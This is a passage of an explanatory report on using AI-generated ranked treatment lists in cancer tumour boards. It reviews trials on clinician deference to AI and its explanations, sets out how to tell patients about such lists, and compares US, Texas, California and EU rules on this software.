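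*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders directly, again for diagnosis. The trial randomly assigned 70 American doctors either to see the output of a customised GPT-4 before answering, or to answer first and revise after seeing it. Doctors who saw the output first scored 85% and those who saw it second scored 82%, but the trial was too small to tell whether the difference was real. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the output, so some of their improvement may have come from having a second attempt.

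On the final diagnosis and next steps, the decisions that would matter most to a patient, doctors who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) than those who answered first. This is evidence against answering first, which didn't prevent harm either. When doctors revised their answers, their scores for these decisions rose in 36% of cases but fell in 8%.

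The trial is a poor guide for tumour boards for two reasons. The AI alone averaged 87% (the paper's abstract gives 90%), well above the unaided doctors, so any arrangement that pulled doctors towards its answers would probably have raised their scores. A treatment system no better than the board would not have this advantage. The researchers also planted no errors, so the trial can't show which order works better when the advice is bad.

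The AI was also less independent when it answered after the doctors, because they pasted their own answers into the prompt. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it went first. This happened even though the model had instructions to disregard the doctor's answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) examined the same problem by giving a model no clinician's opinion, an expert's opinion or a poor one. The clinician's input could steer the model toward accurate recommendations or harmful ones.

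In a better arrangement, the software prepares its list from the record alone while the board forms its own view, and the board opens the list afterwards, as the board in Mainz did. Everett and colleagues did not test this version. It may lose some of the benefit of early suggestions, but it keeps the two opinions separate, which the weighting calculation requires. It also leaves a record of what the list changed.

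### Whether visible reasoning helps doctors catch errors

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether doctors notice more of an AI's mistakes when it shows its reasoning. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. One group had no help. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a short reason for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

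Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. The gains from the short answer (5 points) and the ranked list (2.5 points) were not statistically significant.

The researchers conclude that visible reasoning helps doctors identify and correct errors, but their figures support this only in comparison with the ranked list. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step answer in 30.4% of cases, the short answer in 30.6% and the first item on the ranked list in 80%. Part of the benefit of the step-by-step format came from more accurate answers. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, 75% when it gave a short answer and 65% when judged by the top item on its list. Among cases where all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the format made no significant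 difference.

The 80% figure is worrying for anyone designing a ranked list of treatments. It rests on few cases, since GPT-4's first choice was wrong in only 7 of the 20, and these were diagnoses rather than treatments. But Spitzer and colleagues suggest a plausible explanation, that five named options can look complete and stop doctors from thinking of a sixth. An omitted treatment would be harder to notice for the same reason.

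Citations have a similar drawback, because they can make a model more persuasive even when it is wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a model raised 46 doctors' accuracy on medical questions from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a citation supported the model's answer, doctors who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without such a citation. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it came with a supporting citation, compared with 92% when it didn't.

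In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. An explanation is most useful when it includes something a doctor can check, such as the date of a scan. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that people defer to software more when its output is harder to verify.

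### The case against overruling the AI

Some researchers argue that doctors should overrule AI less often. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay that Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla published in JAMA in August 2026. They argue that once AI alone consistently outperforms doctors alone at a task, having a doctor check its work will probably make the results worse.

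The essay's main evidence is a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining people and AI improved results where people outperformed the AI, but did significantly worse than the AI alone where the AI outperformed people. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that doctors working with AI did no better than AI alone. The essay attributes this partly to algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice from software even after learning that it is more accurate, which is strongest among highly trained experts.

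Individual trials fit this pattern. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors a language model for diagnosis and others only their usual resources. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors had median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the group without it. Poor prompting doesn't seem to fully explain this result. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* analysed doctors' chat logs from two trials and found that those who pasted in the whole case scored no higher than those who typed short queries.

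*AI Consilium* summarises a 2025 trial in which doctors with GPT-4 managed patients better than doctors without it, but took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the HCC-STAR study, attendings with the list chose the best first treatment less often than the model alone, although the marking favoured the model.

Bayes' rule supports the argument if its premise is true. A doctor who is 75% confident in X puts its odds at 3 to 1. If an independent system that is right 90% of the time recommends Y, the odds become 3 × (0.10 ÷ 0.90), or 1 to 3. The doctor's confidence in X should therefore fall to 25%, and sticking with X would usually be a mistake.

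So the dispute is about whether AI is that much better at choosing treatments for real patients. Most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, as the essay's writers acknowledge, and a written case normally contains everything needed to answer it. One of their stronger examples involves real treatment: patients with type 2 diabetes who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 for standard care. But insulin has a measurable target, and a blood sugar reading soon shows whether the dose was right. A tumour board may wait years to learn how a patient did. (Two of the essay's four writers also have financial interests in medical AI companies.)

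A doctor's right to overrule the software isn't a safeguard by itself. AHRQ, the US government's agency for healthcare research, points out that human review depends on reviewers being effective and consistent, which they aren't always. An override is most likely to help when the doctor knows something the software didn't, such as a kidney result or a patient's refusal of surgery. If the board's only reason for overriding is that it always uses another drug, it should take the disagreement more seriously.

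### A procedure for the team

The evidence doesn't show which way of using a list is best, and nobody seems to have tested the following steps together. They are still a reasonable way to keep the board's opinion independent and make errors easier to find.

1. Record the team's own view before opening the list. It needs only the preferred treatment, the main reason and a rough level of confidence. The software should not receive this view.
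2. Look for omitted options before discussing the order. The surgeon, the radiotherapy specialist and the drug specialist should each consider whether a treatment from their own field is missing, including any suitable clinical trial.
3. Check the facts and sources that decide between the leading options. Someone should compare the stage, latest scan, earlier treatments and relevant test results with the original documents, then open the cited guideline and make sure it applies to this patient.
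4. Ask what the system did not know. A specialist nurse may know that the patient is frailer than the record suggests, or cares for someone at home. A result may still be pending.
5. Record the final decision and the reason for following or overriding the list. "The AI agreed" is not enough, because the agreement may come from a shared source.

*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision. Reviewers can then count how often clinicians changed a correct decision to an incorrect one after seeing the AI's result, and how often they corrected a mistake.

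A team with three minutes per patient can't do all this during the meeting. Whoever prepares the case could check the facts beforehand, and the team could spend most of its time on patients for whom it disagrees with the list. The facts still need to be checked when the team agrees with the list.

For the woman with laryngeal cancer, it would have led someone back to the referral letter even if the board and the list had both ranked cisplatin first. The final entry could then read: "Cisplatin rejected. Filtration rate 38, on scanned page of GP letter, missing from the AI summary."

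## What the patient should be told and how

The entry "Cisplatin rejected. Filtration rate 38" is useful to colleagues, but the woman with laryngeal cancer needs to be told that the drug could damage her kidneys further, what the team suggests instead, and what else she could choose.

### What a patient needs in order to choose

The clinician should first tell the patient that there is a choice, which is easy to forget when a list has an obvious first item. This is standard advice, but Pieterse, Brandes and colleagues noted in *Fostering Patient Choice Awareness and Presenting Treatment Options Neutrally* that there was little evidence on whether it makes patients more involved. The clinician should then describe every reasonable option, including no treatment for now, which a list may leave out because language models tend to recommend more treatment than tumour boards do.

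The clinician should give benefits and harms as absolute numbers, because "cuts the risk by two-thirds" sounds equally impressive whether the risk was 15% or 3%. The clinician should also explain how uncertain these numbers are and that they can't show whether this patient will benefit.

Patients also need to know why an option does or doesn't suit them. "Your kidneys filter too slowly for this drug" is a more useful explanation than "Guidelines recommend it" because it gives a reason specific to the patient, which they can question or correct.

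Finally, the patient should know what the AI contributed and the name of the doctor who remains responsible for her treatment. A sentence or two is usually enough to explain this.

In the trial protocol *An individualized patient-reported outcome measure (PROM) based patient decision aid*, a good decision requires the patient to be knowledgeable and to choose in line with their own values. These two criteria are a useful test of whether the communication has worked. A patient can leave the clinic satisfied without meeting either one.

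### Reasons for the treatment and reasons for the ranking

Patients who are told what each treatment would do to them can choose well without knowing much about the software that ranked the options, just as they can without knowing how an MRI scanner works. An explanation of the software would cover which documents it used, what it sorted the options by and who checked the result.

The second explanation is also harder to get right. A rationale is faithful if it gives the reasons that produced the output. A language model can generate a rationale that is fluent and medically accurate but not faithful.

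Suppose the software ranks surgery first "because the tumour is close to the cartilage". A developer could delete that detail from the record and rerun the software several times, because its answers vary. If surgery still comes first every time, the software didn't need the detail to rank surgery first. The tumour's position may still be a good reason for surgery. If a surgeon agrees that it is, the clinician should give it to the patient as the team's reason, not as an explanation of the software's ranking.

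### How laypeople and doctors respond to AI explanations

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested how reading such explanations affects people. The final version appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. One model classified photographs of skin. GPT-4V, a much older model than those of 2026, then wrote the explanations by giving plausible reasons for the first model's answers.

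The researchers asked 623 people without medical training to judge whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Participants saw its answer in one of four formats. The table shows how the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
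|---|---|---|
| Answer and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map of the important areas | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanations raised accuracy by 7.7 points on average, compared with 4.8 for the answer alone, because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects in the table stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, the written explanation would be worse than the answer alone when the AI was right less than about 58% of the time. A system that ranks treatments might be that inaccurate in complicated cases.

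In one case, the first model misclassified an irregular but harmless mole as melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation cited the different shapes of the mole's two halves, which sounds like a good reason to anyone who doesn't know that harmless moles can look like that. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* also reports that laypeople found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

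The study also included 153 primary care doctors, whose accuracy barely changed when the AI was wrong. They had a harder task, naming the condition themselves, and without help their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes their expertise as a firewall, which is a generous reading of this result.

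When 320 medical students did the same task as the doctors, they deferred to the AI more, which is better evidence that expertise protects against deference. But the doctors were also influenced. When they saw a written explanation before making their own judgement, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. MIT IMES reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone, but the difference between that and the written explanations could be due to chance.

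Classifying a mole is very different from choosing a cancer treatment, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have made the explanations sound confident. Still, a hospital shouldn't give patients the software's rationale unless a clinician has checked it, because patients have little to judge it against.

### How a list can steer the choice

The order of information in a list may also affect how patients judge treatments. *Understanding the effect of information presentation order* notes that in earlier research people judged treatments more negatively when they read about the risks after the benefits. *Testing whether decision aids introduce cognitive biases* (2010) found that women reading about tamoxifen to prevent breast cancer worried more about side effects and thought less of the benefits when they read about the risks last. The effect disappeared among women who also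 received information about competing health risks, so providing this context may partly help.

The order of information can help too. In an experiment on sleep apnoea treatments, people who saw the features that mattered most to them first were more likely to choose the treatment that best matched their values. Naming the options also affects what people choose. Among 536 people using decision aids about statins, 56% chose the statin when the aid didn't name the options, compared with 25% when it did.

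A default, meaning an option already selected on a form, may be the closest comparison to a ranked list. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* reports an experiment in which Chinese patients with advanced cancer filled in forms about their care at the end of life. When life extension was the default, 66% kept it. When comfort care was the default, 32.6% chose life extension. The size of the effect is uncertain because two forms with no default also gave different results (58.1% and 37.2% chose life extension).

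*Framing the Default* cites a meta-analysis that found defaults have a fairly large effect on average, and lists several explanations: keeping the default takes less effort, it may preserve the current situation, and people assume that whoever set it was recommending it. The last explanation applies most directly to a ranked list, since a patient who sees surgery ranked first will naturally assume that an expert put it there for a good reason. According to *Decision Science Can Inform Clinical Trade-Offs Regarding Cardiotoxic Cancer Treatments*, patients are much more likely to choose the option their clinician presents as the default.

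The ethicist Blumenthal-Barby told Medical News Today that a decision aid may sometimes be justified in steering patients towards one option. Her examples include monitoring early prostate cancer instead of treating it, a reasonable choice that doctors often fail to offer. Her argument is a good one when somebody has chosen the nudge deliberately and can defend it, but an AI may rank options in an order that nobody deliberately chose.

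These experiments add to the case for leaving the leading options unordered until the patient has said what matters to them, although none tested an AI's ranked list. Showing the same outcomes in the same format for each option should also help.

### Asking about priorities before ranking

The ranking depends on how much weight each outcome receives, so somebody should ask the patient how much each outcome matters to them before the software ranks anything. If a patient emphasizes survival after seeing surgery ranked first, it is hard to tell whether the ranking influenced them.

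A clinician can start by asking how involved the patient wants to be. In *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction*, Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues (2026) asked 71 kidney transplant patients in Berlin this question. About 48% wanted to make the final choice themselves, 44% wanted to share it with their doctor, and 8% wanted the doctor to make it. Other groups of patients may answer differently, but a clinician can't guess what an individual patient will prefer.

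The clinician could next ask an open question, such as "What would you find hardest to give up?" From the answer, the team might learn that the man with prostate cancer looks after his wife. The clinician can then ask about the outcomes that differ between the options.

Many decision aids ask patients to rate how important each outcome is. Rating scales are quick, but patients can rate everything as very important, which doesn't help anyone choose. Asking about a trade-off is more informative. A nurse could ask the larynx patient with healthy kidneys whether she would accept 5 fewer chances in 100 of surviving five years in exchange for 65 more chances in 100 of keeping natural speech. Her answer is enough to decide which treatment comes first, so nobody has to ask her for a numerical weight.

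A specialist nurse could ask these questions before the team meets and record the answers in the patient's own words. The oncologist should ask again afterwards, because people may change their minds once they know what a treatment involves.

### What the standards for decision aids require

Designers of patient decision aids have already faced most of these problems. *Clinician Needs and Requirements for a Decision Aid Navigator* summarises a 2024 Cochrane review of 209 studies, which found that the aids increased patients' knowledge, made their perception of risk more accurate and brought their choices closer to their values.

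The usual benchmark is the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), whose 2013 version has three levels of criteria. To count as a decision aid, the material must describe the condition, the decision, the options, the benefits and harms of each, and what it is like to live with the results. For certification, it must also present benefits and harms in equal detail, cite its evidence, state how uncertain the probabilities are, and give its publication date, update policy and source of funding. The remaining criteria concern quality and include asking patients which outcomes matter most to them and explaining what would happen without treatment.

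A bare ranked list would fail at the first level, because it doesn't describe harms or life after treatment. A fuller AI-generated document could meet many of the criteria, but if the software writes a new one for each patient, developers can't test each document with patients before anyone relies on it, as they can with a printed leaflet. The hospital could test a fixed template with patients and have a clinician check what the software puts in it.

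### Trials of AI-enabled decision aids

*Systematic review to understand users perspectives on AI-enabled decision aids* defines AI-enabled decision aids as tools that use machine learning to tailor recommendations to a patient's preferences, history and current condition. The most relevant early trial concerned knee replacement, a decision that many patients face and that depends on their preferences. In *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) studied 129 patients with advanced osteoarthritis at a clinic in Austin, Texas.

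Both groups received the same educational material. The intervention group also rated their preferences and received a report predicting their chances of benefit and complications after surgery. They scored 68.9 out of 100 for the quality of the decision process, compared with 48.8 in the other group. Their consultations were about two minutes longer, though that difference could be due to chance.

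The score reflects how fully patients felt the clinician had discussed the options and their wishes. The surgeons knew which patients had the report and may have talked to them differently, which would raise the score directly. The trial also can't separate the effect of the AI's predictions from the effect of the simpler step of asking patients what they wanted.

*Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* (Jayakumar, Rathouz and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial by the same clinic. Among 201 patients, those with the full aid again scored higher for decision quality (84.4 against 71.4). They also had less regret after six to nine months. But the groups scored almost the same (25.6 and 25.0) on CollaboRATE, a short questionnaire about shared decision-making.

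The most surprising result was in knee health, which after six to nine months averaged 69.5 out of 100 in the group with the aid and 47.0 in the other group. More patients in the group with the aid had a knee replacement (24.8%, compared with 15.0%), but this can't explain the whole gap, because each extra operation would have had to improve a knee by about 230 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers suggest that better-prepared patients kept to their treatment plans. That may be part of it, but the patients knew which version they had received and reported their own results, so an independent team should repeat the trial before anyone relies on this result.

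The model also predicts only how a patient will do with surgery, not without it, because the developers trained it on more than 700,000 people who had all had a knee replacement. The university has a royalty agreement with the company that sells the aid. Two of the researchers helped develop the aid, although they report no personal financial interest.

A third trial shows why feeling certain isn't enough. In *Web-Based Personalized Machine Learning Recommendations to Enhance Shared Decision-Making*, Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a decision aid with 367 Taiwanese men who were deciding whether to have a prostate-specific antigen test. All the men watched a video, received counselling and rated their concerns. About half also saw a message that began "Your most likely choice is" and gave a prediction based on what similar men had chosen.

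Men who saw the message felt less conflict about the decision. Of those whose message predicted that they would accept the test, 50.7% did, compared with 24.2% of the control group. The researchers conclude that the recommendation strongly influenced choices, but the model was meant to pick out men who already leaned towards the test, so these men might have accepted it anyway. Of all the men who saw a message, 29.7% accepted the test, and the difference from 24.2% could be due to chance.

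The predictions were also poor. Only about half of the men the model marked as likely to accept did so. Based on its accuracy in development, and assuming that about 24% of men would accept anyway, the figure should have been roughly 88%. Men felt more confident after reading predictions that were often wrong, and even a correct prediction would have shown them only what other men chose.

Osmanodja and colleagues studied 76 kidney transplant patients. They added an AI estimate of the risk that the transplant would fail within a year to some patients' records, hoping that it would prompt doctors to discuss what might come next. Doctors had these conversations with 39% of those patients and 40% of the others. The model predicted failure well, but all except one of the doctors reported using it in 30% of visits or fewer.

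*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* concludes that the evidence supports "cautious interest" in these tools, which seems about right.

### Whether to tell every patient that AI was used

A patient who asks whether AI helped should get a truthful answer. It is less clear whether clinicians should always volunteer the information.

One argument for telling patients about a ranking is that it contains value judgements, which they can object to only if they know it exists. Patients who know can also correct their records. If an oncologist says that a program worked from a patient's notes, the patient may ask whether they mention his wife. A patient who discovers the software later, perhaps by reading the record, may wonder what else the doctor left out.

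On the other hand, doctors don't announce every risk calculator they use, and consultations are short. If hospitals attach a notice to every program that contains some AI, patients will probably stop reading the notices. Disclosure can also become a way to pass responsibility to patients, who can't check the software.

An AI label may also change how people judge the advice. *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* (Hedrih, 2025) describes experiments by Shekar and colleagues in which people rated answers to medical questions. They trusted accurate AI answers more when the researchers attributed them to a doctor. A patient might therefore reject sound advice because it carries an AI label.

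But the same experiments show that people don't judge answers well when the label is left out. They rated inaccurate AI answers about as highly as doctors' answers and were often willing to follow them. The AI answers came from GPT-3, a very old model, and the doctors' answers came from an online forum, so neither is much like advice from an oncologist the patient has met.

A sensible rule is to tell patients when AI affected which treatments the team considered or in what order, though the law may require more. Clinicians don't need to mention software that only books the appointment. They should avoid using "the AI agrees with us" to persuade a patient, since that agreement may be very weak evidence that the recommendation is right.

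### Patients who bring their own chatbot's ranking

Some patients will have a ranked list of treatments before the hospital shows them one. *Research into how AI can help users understand skin conditions* (Sayres and Liu, 2026), a post by two Google researchers, reports that one-third of adults use AI for health information. Columbia DBMI points out that when a chatbot gives a patient a wrong answer, the doctor has to work out what is happening and also talk the patient out of something they already believe.

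Still, dismissing the list would be a mistake. Patients may have told the chatbot things that aren't in the hospital's record, such as a side effect they never reported or a trip they refuse to miss. They may also have left out the stage of the cancer or an important test result. A good first question is therefore "What did you tell it?" The clinician can then look for any option the team hadn't considered and explain why it does or doesn't suit the patient.

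Agreement between the patient's chatbot and the hospital's software is weak reassurance, as it is between any two language models. If they disagree, the clinician should check whether both were given the same facts before trying to explain the difference.

Chatbots may be better at helping patients understand a problem than at helping them decide what to do. Practical Dermatology's *AI Dermatology Tools Improve Patient Diagnostic Accuracy in Survey Study* (2026) reports a randomised study of 2,345 Americans in which an AI tool helped people identify skin conditions more accurately but only modestly improved their decisions about the next step. Xu, the study's lead researcher, suggests that patients should arrive with what they have noticed and learned, what remains uncertain and what they want to ask. A patient could ask a chatbot to help prepare this list instead of asking it to rank treatments.

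### A consultation after the team and the AI disagreed

How much a clinician needs to explain depends on why the team and the software disagreed. For the woman with failing kidneys, one sentence would be enough: "The program's summary had missed your kidney result, so we didn't follow its suggestion." She doesn't need to hear about scanned pages. A disagreement about priorities takes longer to discuss, because the patient has to help settle it.

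In this invented example, the patient with laryngeal cancer and healthy kidneys comes to the clinic with her daughter. The hospital's software ranks treatments by five-year survival and has put surgery first, but the team has recommended chemoradiation.

The oncologist begins by asking the patient what matters most to her. She says she wants to live as long as she can, but she phones her sister in Canada every Sunday and can't imagine typing to her instead.

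"Two treatments could cure this," the oncologist says. "One is an operation, which would probably mean removing your voice box. The other is radiotherapy with a chemotherapy drug, over about seven weeks. You could also decide to have neither. We'd treat your symptoms, but the cancer would keep growing."

She puts a sheet on the table with the two treatments side by side. "Out of 100 people like you, about 70 are alive five years after the operation, and about 65 after the radiotherapy. We can't be sure that gap is real. About 10 of the 100 can speak naturally after the operation, and about 75 after the radiotherapy. People who lose their voice box can learn other ways to speak. The radiotherapy will make swallowing painful for a while, and for some people it stays difficult. If the cancer comes back, you might need the operation anyway."

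"Which would you have?" the patient asks.

"The team suggested radiotherapy, and I agree. We also use a computer program that goes through your record and suggests treatments, and it put the operation first. It ranks treatments by survival alone. We thought the operation would give you a slightly better chance of survival but leave your speech much worse. Some people would still choose it."

Her daughter asks whether the computer could have found something the doctors had missed.

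"We wondered that too, so we went back to the scans and checked its reasons. There was nothing new in them."

"So it's up to me," the patient says.

"It's your choice, and I'll help you with it. I'm responsible for your care whichever you choose."

Before answering, she asks whether she could meet somebody who has had the operation. The oncologist says the specialist nurse can arrange it and books her in again for the following week.

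## What the law requires

The oncologist in that consultation told her patient about the computer program. In Texas, a statute would have required her to do so. England has no such statute, and the courts do not appear to have decided whether the ordinary law on consent requires doctors to tell patients. The rules on selling such software vary just as much from place to place.

To compare them, suppose a company sells software that reads a cancer patient's written record and gives the tumour board a ranked list of treatments, with reasons. The software also produces a plain-language version for patients to read on their phones.

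### United States: when a ranked list is not a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to help diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted software that supports clinicians' decisions if it meets four conditions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets those conditions and which products it intends to regulate. This guidance isn't binding. The FDA last corrected it on 29 January 2026 and still listed it as final that September.

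| Condition for the exemption | Does the example meet it? |
|---|---|
| The software does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Yes if it reads the radiologist's report, no if it reads the scan |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as the patient's record, guidelines and published studies | Yes for guidelines and trials, doubtful for a store of one hospital's past decisions |
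| It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional | Yes for the board's list, no for the patient's version |
| It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend them to rely primarily on the software | Depends on what the list shows |

A system that searches a hospital's past decisions, as HemaGuide does for some patients, might fall outside the exemption. The FDA expects the information an exempt system uses to be as well verified as guidelines or peer-reviewed studies, and past decisions rarely are.

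Using genetic data can also make a product lose its exemption. Software can remain exempt if it takes the result of an FDA-authorised test for a particular lung cancer mutation and lists the drugs approved for use with that test. But the FDA classes a file of genetic variants from a sequencing machine as a pattern, so software that uses such a file to recommend drugs is a device, even if all the drugs are approved. The patients whose treatment depends on this kind of data often have late-stage disease.

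The FDA explicitly accepts prioritised lists of treatment options. It treats a single, specific instruction differently, because software exempt from the device rules must support a clinician's judgement rather than replace it. The FDA previously interpreted the exemption as requiring several options. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics complained that this forced developers to add artificial choices when guidelines pointed to one best option. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This is weaker than an exemption because, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out, the FDA can withdraw its enforcement discretion for one product or a whole category.

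Software that recommended only radiotherapy for the 72-year-old man with prostate cancer would not qualify for this leniency, because surgery or hormone treatment alone may also be appropriate for him. Software that ranked all three options could be exempt. The rule therefore gives developers a commercial reason to show alternatives.

### What independent review demands

The condition about independent review is probably the hardest for a language model to meet. The FDA illustrates it with two systems, one that ranks chemotherapy drugs and one that ranks treatments for depression. Both compare the patient's diagnosis and demographics with a database of clinical studies, and neither is meant for urgent decisions.

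The chemotherapy list is exempt because it gives the doctor the full study reports with a summary of each study's strength, explains how it ordered the drugs, identifies the studies that best match the patient, and shows the warnings on each drug's label. The depression list is a device because it leaves out the full reports and the warnings and doesn't identify the best-matching studies.

The FDA also recommends a plain-language description of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies, along with a notice of any missing or unexpected input. The software that assessed the woman with failing kidneys would not meet the last recommendation, because it didn't flag the missing result.

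If a language model's stated reason played no part in producing the ranking, a doctor who reviews that reason is not reviewing the basis of the recommendation. A developer would be in a stronger legal position if the ranking followed a stated rule that a doctor could check, such as the preferences in the clinical guideline. None of the FDA's examples involves a language model, so it is unclear how much explanation the agency would require for one.

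The condition also concerns what the maker intends, which may differ from what happens in the meeting. In its examples of exempt lists, the FDA assumes that the clinician has enough time to assess the underlying studies or guidelines, but a board with three minutes for each patient doesn't have that time. The software could be exempt even though the board relies on it heavily.

Software for urgent decisions falls outside the exemption because, according to the FDA, clinicians under time pressure can't review the basis of a recommendation and are more prone to automation bias. A tumour board's decision can usually wait a few days, but software that told an emergency doctor how to treat a tumour pressing on the spinal cord, which can cause permanent paralysis, would be a device.

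### The patient's version and state disclosure laws

The exemption covers only recommendations to health care professionals, meaning people with a licence, registration or certificate to provide care. The company's second product doesn't qualify because its readers aren't professionals. Software that supports patients or their carers, or gives them recommendations, is a device, however well it explains those recommendations. One justification is that independent review protects people only if the reviewer has the training to find a mistake, and most patients lack that training.

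The FDA can treat each function of a product separately, so the same company could sell an exempt list for the board and a regulated version for patients. If an oncologist reads the board's list and then writes her own summary for the patient, the list probably does not become a device, because the software made its recommendations to her.

Federal device law doesn't require doctors to tell patients when they use software that ranks treatment options, but some states do. A Texas law in force since September 2025 allows practitioners to use AI to recommend a diagnosis or course of treatment from a patient's record if they review its output. They must also tell the patient that they use it. A second Texas law, in force since January 2026, requires disclosure of AI used in treatment by the day the treatment starts, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

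California's law, in force since January 2025, covers messages to patients rather than decisions about their care. If a clinic uses generative AI to write to them about their health, the message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a human. The clinic can leave these out if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message.

A Texas doctor who bases her advice on the board's list therefore has to tell the patient about it, even if the patient never sees the list. This California law requires no notice for the board's list, but it does require one for the version on the patient's phone unless a professional has checked it.

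### European Union: device classes and the AI Act

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption. Under its 2017 Medical Devices Regulation, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for choosing an individual patient's treatment, even if specialists review every suggestion. The same rule applies to the version for patients.

Rule 11 of that regulation puts software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The software moves up to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in health or a surgical intervention, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. The wrong cancer treatment can kill, so a literal reading puts the ranked list in class III. A manufacturer might argue for a lower class because specialists check the list first. In all three classes, an independent organisation called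 a notified body must assess the product before sale.

Under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, an AI system is high-risk if it is itself a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs assessment by a third party. Both versions of the example need that assessment, so both would be high-risk.

Most of the resulting duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed these duties for medical devices until 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned. Lawmakers cited delays in preparing technical standards and national authorities.

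The AI Act deal did not exempt medical devices. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, complains in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) that industrial AI won an exemption after pressure from Germany while medical technology did not. The association had wanted companies to meet the AI requirements through device law alone, which may still happen. A proposal the European Commission made in December 2025 would make the device rules the primary framework, according to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026).

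From August 2028, Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require the company to design the software so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and disregard or override its output. Article 26 will require the hospital to follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, monitor the software and keep its logs for at least six months.

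Under the Act, a hospital is a deployer because it uses the system under its own authority. A hospital that develops a system and puts it into service under its own name is also a provider, according to the definitions in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act. It then has a provider's duties as well as a deployer's.

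The Commission may narrow some of these duties before they take effect. By August 2027 it must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that it can limit the AI Act's requirements. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25, which include the design requirements for human oversight. It doesn't cover Article 26, so hospitals are less likely than manufacturers to have their duties reduced.

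Products already on the market when the duties start also get a grace period. Their suppliers can keep selling them without meeting the new requirements until the design changes significantly, at which point all the requirements apply. A supplier that replaced the underlying language model would find it hard to argue that the design had not changed, because the switch can greatly alter the answers.

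Companies and hospitals must already take measures to help their staff understand AI, although the Omnibus softened this duty and they need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. Since August 2026, providers of systems that interact directly with people have also had to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This rule applies to the patient's version if it answers questions as a chatbot, but it is less clear whether it applies to a static list on a screen.

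### Whether a European patient can demand an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that relied on a high-risk system and significantly affected them. But it covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage and decisions about eligibility for public services. Medical devices are high-risk under Annex I, so a patient can't use Article 86 to ask why a system ranked surgery first for her, unless someone also used the system for an Annex III purpose. The Act also requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system in decisions about them, but again only for Annex III uses.

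The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may fill part of this gap. Its Article 22 restricts decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision uses health data, Article 22 generally requires the person's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest. People subject to such a decision can also ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it.

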